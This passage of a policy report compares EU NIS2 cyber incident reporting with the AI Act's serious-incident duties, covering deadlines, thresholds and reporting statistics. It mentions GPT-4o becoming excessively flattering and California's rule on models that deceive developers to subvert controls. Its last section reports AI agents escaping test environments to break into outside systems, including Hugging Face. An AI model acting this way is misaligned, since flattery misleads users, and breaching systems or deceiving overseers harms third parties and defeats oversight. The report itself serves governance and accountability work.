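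The paper contains an earlier form of the over-reporting hypothesis. The researchers suggest that organisations may now notify authorities before they know whether they are responsible, and that the deadlines in the GDPR and NIS2 have probably encouraged this. NIS2 cannot have influenced these eight cases, because they all happened before it applied. None of them is a clear example of a needless report. STT comes closest, because the attackers' claim to have stolen all its data turned out to be false, but the ransomware attack was real. The researchers also raise the opposite possibility, that some organisations have misread the GDPR and failed to report breaches.

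### Thirty reports and 89 incidents

UK data on incident reporting is evidence about NIS2's predecessor, the 2016 NIS Directive, because the UK kept rules based on that directive after leaving the EU. GCHQ, the intelligence agency that collects the reports nationally, is exempt from freedom of information law. Ali and Hicks (2026), in *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations*, therefore sent 22 requests to sector regulators and other public bodies. They counted 103 reports for 2024, 30 of which concerned cyber security. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ and funded the study, counted 89 "highly significant and significant" incidents in its own 2024 reporting year.

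A compliance rate is the share of legally reportable incidents that organisations reported. Dividing 30 by 89, which gives 34%, doesn't measure this, because the 89 incidents include attacks on large organisations and government bodies outside the NIS rules, which had no duty to report. The NCSC also applies its own severity scale, whereas the regulators mostly look at disruption. In the English health sector, for example, an incident is reportable if it puts more than 50 patients at risk of clinical harm.

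The periods also differ. The NCSC counted 89 incidents from September 2023 to August 2024 and 204 in the following year. If incidents were spread evenly within each of those years, calendar year 2024 would have had about 127.

The count of 30 reports needs adjusting too. Five concern a single breach at SMS-Teknik, a supplier to Scottish health boards. Another eight come from Northern Ireland, where the finance department said that none of them was a direct attack on the organisation concerned. Nobody has matched the two lists, so it is unknown how many of the 30 are among the 89.

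Ali and Hicks acknowledge most of these differences. They estimate that NIS reporting may miss around two-thirds of the NCSC's incidents, which is a fair, if rough, measure of how much the rules capture. But they also call the gap "under-reporting", which wrongly suggests that organisations broke the rules.

Their data also give some support to the over-reporting hypothesis, which they do not discuss. Three authorities separately counted the reports that fell below their thresholds: 48 of 54 for the health department, 5 of 14 for water in England and Wales, and 6 of 11 for digital services. Together that is 59 of 79, or about three-quarters. So some organisations report more than they must, even under the older rules, which have no 24-hour warning. The five water reports below the threshold were probably still useful, since all of them concerned cyber security incidents.

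The quality of the information is more worrying. The health department knew that five of its incidents were ransomware attacks, but had no data on how the attackers got in. Without that information, an authority can't tell other hospitals which weakness to fix.

*The GDPR's Rules on Data Breaches* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, Asghari and colleagues, 2023) cites data showing that US companies on average took the maximum time the law allowed, often 30 to 60 days, before telling affected people about a breach. Such notices bring publicity that a confidential report to a CSIRT does not, and the companies may have needed the time to investigate. Still, the finding suggests that organisations may wait until a deadline rather than report as soon as they can.

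### Official counts

ENISA must share its findings from the countries' NIS2 summaries with the national authorities every six months. It gives the public less information, publishing anonymised totals through a system called CIRAS. In CERT.at's *Incident Reporting* (2026), Otmar Lendl of Austria's response team argues that these totals are not fit for decision-making.

His main complaint is that the totals mix different things. The first eight years of data seem to come only from telecoms companies, with the NIS sectors appearing from 2020. The legal basis for telecoms reporting has since changed too. ENISA's *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (2025) notes that NIS2 repealed the old telecoms provisions from 18 October 2024. Because countries began applying NIS2 at different times, any jump in reports is spread over more than two years. Lendl proposes counting months from the date each country's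 law took effect, which would make any jump visible.

He is also suspicious of a sudden change in the reported causes of incidents. For years, system failures far outnumbered malicious actions in the EU figures, but in 2025 malicious actions overtook them. Attacks may have increased, but a rise in voluntary reporting could produce the same change, because voluntary reports in Austria's data are much more likely than mandatory ones to concern malicious activity. Countries may also apply different thresholds. Lendl heard from one mid-sized country that it reports even fewer incidents than Austria, and he warns that a small country with a low threshold could outweigh larger ones in the EU figures.

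Belgium allows a cleaner comparison because its NIS2 law took effect on time, in October 2024, making 2025 the first full year under it. The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium recorded 635 notifications in 2025, nearly 70% more than in 2024 (*More attacks, more reporting*, 2026). Of these, 556 were cyber-related, up 58%. The centre attributes the growth partly to stricter reporting duties under NIS2 and DORA, and partly to better detection and more attacks, but does not say how much each contributed.

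The percentages imply that notifications unrelated to cyber attacks or similar incidents rose from about 22 to 79. The rise fits the over-reporting hypothesis, but it also fits the simpler explanation that organisations have started to report technical failures, which both laws cover as well as attacks.

Technical failures can account for most reported incidents. Financial institutions reported 3,383 major incidents under DORA in 2025, and about 10% concerned cyber security, according to Solutions Magazine's *Of the 3,383 incidents recorded in 2025, cybersecurity accounted for only 10%*. The share was 29% in the UK study and 88% in Belgium, so the total number of incidents is a poor guide to the number of attacks.

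Some national figures do not measure mandatory reporting. CARNET's *National CERT Annual Report for 2025* (2026) records 1,513 incidents in Croatia in 2025, including cases that the response team discovered itself. About half of the incidents were phishing or unwanted messages.

### How to measure delay and quality

None of these counts measures the rate of false positives or the share of reportable incidents that organisations did not report. Simone Busetti, one of Ruohonen's co-authors on the crisis management paper, wrote *Evaluating Incident Reporting in Cybersecurity* (*Government Information Quarterly*, 2025) with Francesco Scanni. Ruohonen and colleagues cite it when they call for research on the quality of reports, especially final reports. Its subtitle, *From Threat Detection to Policy Learning*, suggests two purposes that need different tests. To detect threats, a CSIRT needs quick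 warnings, even incomplete ones, whereas an authority trying to learn from incidents needs final reports that explain the cause, which the English health department did not have.

Speed would be the easier of the two to measure. Ruohonen has already studied how long freedom of information requests take, in *Empirical Reasoning About FOI Request Delays in the European Union* (2025). A similar study of NIS2 would record when each organisation became aware of an incident and when it sent its warning, notification and final report. Researchers could then compare delays across countries and sectors. They could also check early warnings against final reports to see how many warnings were wrong, which the common EU templates should make easier.

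The hard part of measuring reporting delays would be establishing the starting time. People who request a document know when they asked for it, but only the organisation knows when it became aware of an incident. Ali and Hicks report that 11 of 20 Scottish notifications reached the government more than 72 hours after the incident occurred. Some of those may still have been on time, if the organisation discovered the incident late. An unreported incident, unlike an unanswered request, may also leave no record with any authority. A study of delays would therefore measure punctuality only among organisations that report.

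## The rules as a model for AI incident reporting

Ruohonen does not appear to have proposed NIS2 as a model for reporting AI incidents, so the comparison draws on the laws themselves and on other researchers' work. His most closely related papers have other subjects. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) discusses discrimination under the AI Act and the GDPR, and *A Review of Product Safety Regulations in the European Union* (2021) came out three years before the AI Act became law.

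The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) already contains two reporting duties. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, the companies that develop systems for uses such as recruitment, policing or running a power grid. Article 55 applies to developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones.

### What the AI Act requires

Both duties concern a "serious incident", defined as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results (quoted in Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026).

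- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The AI Act's wording covers only incidents in which harm has happened, while NIS2 also covers incidents capable of causing severe disruption.

The current text on the European Commission's *Article 73* page requires a provider to report immediately once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is normally due no later than 15 days after the provider or the deployer (the organisation using the system) becomes aware of the incident. If someone has died, the limit is 10 days, and a suspected causal link is enough to require a report. The limit is two days for the infrastructure cases and for a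 "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states. The first report may be incomplete.

Article 55 requires reports "without undue delay" but gives no number of days. The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets limits in Measure 9.3 of its safety and security chapter: two days for critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for the other harms. Companies that sign the code also promise an update at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

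Only the Article 55 duty, which has applied since 2 August 2025, has much effect at present. Article 73 took effect on 2 August 2026, a date that the Digital Omnibus on AI did not change, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). This omnibus became law in July 2026 and is separate from the one that would create the single entry point. It did, however, postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. These rules apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The recitals in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attribute the postponement to late technical standards and slow preparation by member states.

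Article 73 is therefore in force but does not seem to apply to anything until December 2027. Even then, it will not apply to most systems already on the market, because the amended Article 111 brings them under the Act only if their design changes significantly.

| | NIS2, Art. 23 | AI Act, Art. 73 | AI Act, Art. 55, with the Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Severe disruption or financial loss, or considerable damage to others, actual or possible | One of the four serious harms | One of the four serious harms; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
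| Who reports | The essential or important entity affected | Provider of the high-risk system | Developer of the model |
| Recipient | National CSIRT or competent authority | Market surveillance authority where the incident occurred, or the EU's AI Office | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| First deadline | 24 hours | 15, 10 or 2 days | No fixed limit in the Act; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days in the code |
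| Follow-up | Notification in 72 hours, final report a month later | Complete report if the first was incomplete, with no deadline | Every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolution |
| Near misses | Voluntary | No duty | No duty |

The omnibus added the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, to the bodies that receive incident reports under Article 73. Reports go to the office when the same company developed both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it, with exceptions that include critical infrastructure.

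### Victims and makers

An organisation that reports under NIS2 is usually the victim of the incident, whereas an AI provider reports a failure of its own product, so they can expect different responses. A CSIRT offers the victim help, but a market surveillance authority has seven days to take "appropriate measures", which can include a recall. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, there is an assurance for general-purpose models that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This is similar to the liability rule in NIS2, but it comes from the Commission, which published it with a reporting template.

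The Cyber Resilience Act is a closer parallel because it also requires manufacturers to report on their own products. They must report a flaw once attackers exploit it, whether or not anyone has measured the damage. An equivalent AI rule might require developers to report dangerous behaviour seen in real use, even if it has not caused any of the four harms.

The AI Act improves on both laws in one respect. It requires a deployer to inform the provider of a serious incident immediately, while neither of the other laws makes a hacked organisation inform the manufacturer. Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that "immediately" means within 24 hours under the Commission's draft guidance.

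### Where Article 73 gives way

Article 73(9) of the AI Act is meant to prevent duplicate reports. If the provider of a high-risk system in one of the Act's listed uses already has equivalent reporting duties under another EU law, it only has to report breaches of fundamental-rights obligations under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) treats NIS2 as such a law. Providers should report other incidents under the sector's own rules, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance*. The Act required the guidance by August 2025. The Commission published the draft that September and does not seem to have issued a final version.

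The exemption depends on who built the system. Suppose an electricity company develops its own AI to balance the grid, and a failure of the system blacks out a city. The company reports to its CSIRT under NIS2, but Article 73(9) does not ensure that an AI regulator learns of the incident. If the company had bought the same system from a supplier outside NIS2, the supplier would also have to report under Article 73.

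Some harms could go unreported under both laws. For example, an IT services company covered by NIS2 might sell a system that ranks emergency calls, and a caller might die because the system gives a heart attack low priority. No server has failed and no data has been tampered with, so there may be no "incident" in the NIS2 sense. If the regulator still treats NIS2 as equivalent, the company would not have to report the death under the AI Act either, unless it also involved a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. The final guidance could prevent this by testing equivalence for each type of harm instead of for each law.

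### Reporting before the cause is clear

Staged reporting is the part of NIS2 that best suits AI, because developers often don't know why a model has misbehaved. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, give the example of an OpenAI update in April 2025 that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI could only suggest that several changes that had each looked beneficial might have combined to cause this. A company in that position can describe the behaviour within a day but may need months to explain it.

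Article 73 accepts an incomplete first report but sets no date for the complete one. A regulator that never receives the explanation of an incident can't warn other developers. NIS2's fixed date for a final report would be worth copying, as the Code of Practice has in effect done.

The content of the reports would have to change. For an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, Ezell and colleagues recommend including activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools the agent used. Such records can contain users' private data, so developers would need rules on what to keep and who may see it. The AI Act at least protects the evidence by barring providers from altering the system, before they inform the authorities, in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

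### Near misses

Voluntary reporting of near misses also looks transferable to AI. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk fields monitor near misses systematically, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent. Public databases fill only part of the gap. The OECD's monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards when *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) examined it, but it draws them from news coverage, which will rarely include failures that a company catches internally.

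Automated monitors of AI systems, like intrusion detection systems, produce many alerts that people then have to check, so a duty to report every blocked action would overwhelm the regulator. A voluntary scheme avoids that, but an AI developer has less reason to volunteer than a hacked water company does, because the developer would be disclosing a defect in its own product. Even mandatory cyber reporting seems to miss many incidents.

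California has chosen a narrow duty instead. Sidhu and colleagues explain that its law SB 53 requires developers to report a model that deceives them in order to subvert their controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. The duty applies even if nobody has been hurt. Developers usually have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

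### Gradual harms

The NIS2 trigger works poorly for harm that builds up without interrupting service. A recruitment tool that rejects slightly too many women can run for years without an outage. No single applicant can see the pattern, and the tool's maker may not either. Sidhu and colleagues point out that detecting such diffuse harm can depend entirely on reports from the people affected. The AI Act's fundamental-rights category is a better trigger for such harm than anything in NIS2.

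It is still unclear whether a thousand unfair rejections count as one incident or a thousand. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of the AI Act with SB 53, which found that neither has a mechanism for adding up related incidents that each fall below the threshold. NIS2 has one for some digital businesses. Under Article 4 of Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690, incidents that recur within six months and have the same apparent root cause count as one significant incident if their combined financial cost is high enough. A similar rule for AI could add up the number of people affected instead of the financial cost.

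It is also harder to determine when a provider became aware of an incident. Suppose an academic publishes figures on 1 March 2028 suggesting that the recruitment tool discriminates, the employer's audit confirms it on 20 March, and the provider traces the problem to its training data on 10 April. The 15-day deadline could fall on 16 March, 4 April or 25 April. The definition of a serious incident makes this worse. It requires that the AI system led to the harm, so a provider can argue that it was not aware of a serious incident until it knew the cause. The Code of Practice has a better rule, which starts the period when the company learns that its model was involved, even if it does not yet know why the model behaved as it did.

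Another objection to extending cyber law to AI at all is that the reporting duties may not reach model developers. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) recommends this route as the most practical one for India, which has no general AI law. But Schwab and colleagues, who mapped rules in twenty jurisdictions including the EU, found that reporting duties borrowed from other fields apply to the organisations already regulated in those fields, such as deployers and supervised firms. A hospital might have to report that its AI failed, while the developer of the underlying model would have no duty to report. The EU avoids this through Article 55, so it has more reason to borrow NIS2's reporting stages than its list of who must report.

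### The agents that left their test environments

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped cybersecurity tests and entered other organisations' systems. An OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that Google announced a similar case involving three companies in September. According to Schwab and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions against real systems or people across ten evaluation runs.

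Article 73 did not yet apply in July, so it did not require a report. Article 55 did apply, but lawyers disagree about whether it covered these events. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable, though future ones may not be. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* the argument that the Act's research exemption places such testing outside the Act. Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model goes on the market, except for "testing in real world conditions". It is doubtful whether that phrase covers a test that reached the real world by accident.

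The harm requirement is a second obstacle because unauthorised access is not one of the four results in the definition. Someone would have to show a result that is, such as serious harm to property or a breach of data protection obligations. The Code of Practice, which both companies have signed, is easier to apply because it names cyberattacks and allows five days to report them.

OpenAI filed a serious incident report, according to Hennis's article for a consultancy, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (2026). It is unclear whether Anthropic filed one. The AI Office judged that the documents the two companies had voluntarily disclosed were insufficient and sent both companies requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*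 (2026).

Under NIS2, the duty to report would have fallen on the organisations that the agents broke into, if the directive covered them, and not on the developers. But if developers had to report incidents "capable of causing" serious harm, the threshold NIS2 uses, OpenAI and Anthropic could have sent a warning without first settling how much damage their agents had done. Ruohonen and colleagues object that nobody knows how probable the harm must be under that wording, and their objection would apply at least as strongly to AI.

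The dispute over Article 55 may soon get an official answer. Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, cites a Bloomberg report that the AI Office could open formal proceedings in December 2026, or in January if the decision is delayed. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.
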